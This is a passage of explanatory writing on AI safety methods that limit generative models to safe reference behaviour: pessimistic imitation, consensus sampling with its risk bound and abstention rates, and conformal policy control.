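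Nobody has tested the remedy on a language model, because the imitator is intractable to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the top set. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they would first want good reason to believe that the ensemble leaves out no important possibility. Networks trained on the same text may all miss the same possibilities.

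*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea in a method that does run on existing models. The algorithm draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. Its risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

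The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z measures how much the models overlap. With R = 10, it is 11% when Z = 0.2 and 99% when Z = 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The guarantee also assumes models that are already safe, so it doesn't show that a model that imitates safe people is safe.

This kind of caution limits what a model can achieve. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They aim for decent performance above the human level without catastrophe, rather than the best possible performance.

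Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use measured risk instead of a fixed divergence to limit how far a new policy may depart from a safe reference policy. They set the limit using data from the reference policy, with a finite-sample guarantee that risk stays within the user's tolerance. The method doesn't require a correct model class, which removes one of the pessimistic imitator's main weaknesses. It does require the reference policy to be safe, so when the only reference is a clone, someone must first establish that the clone is safe.
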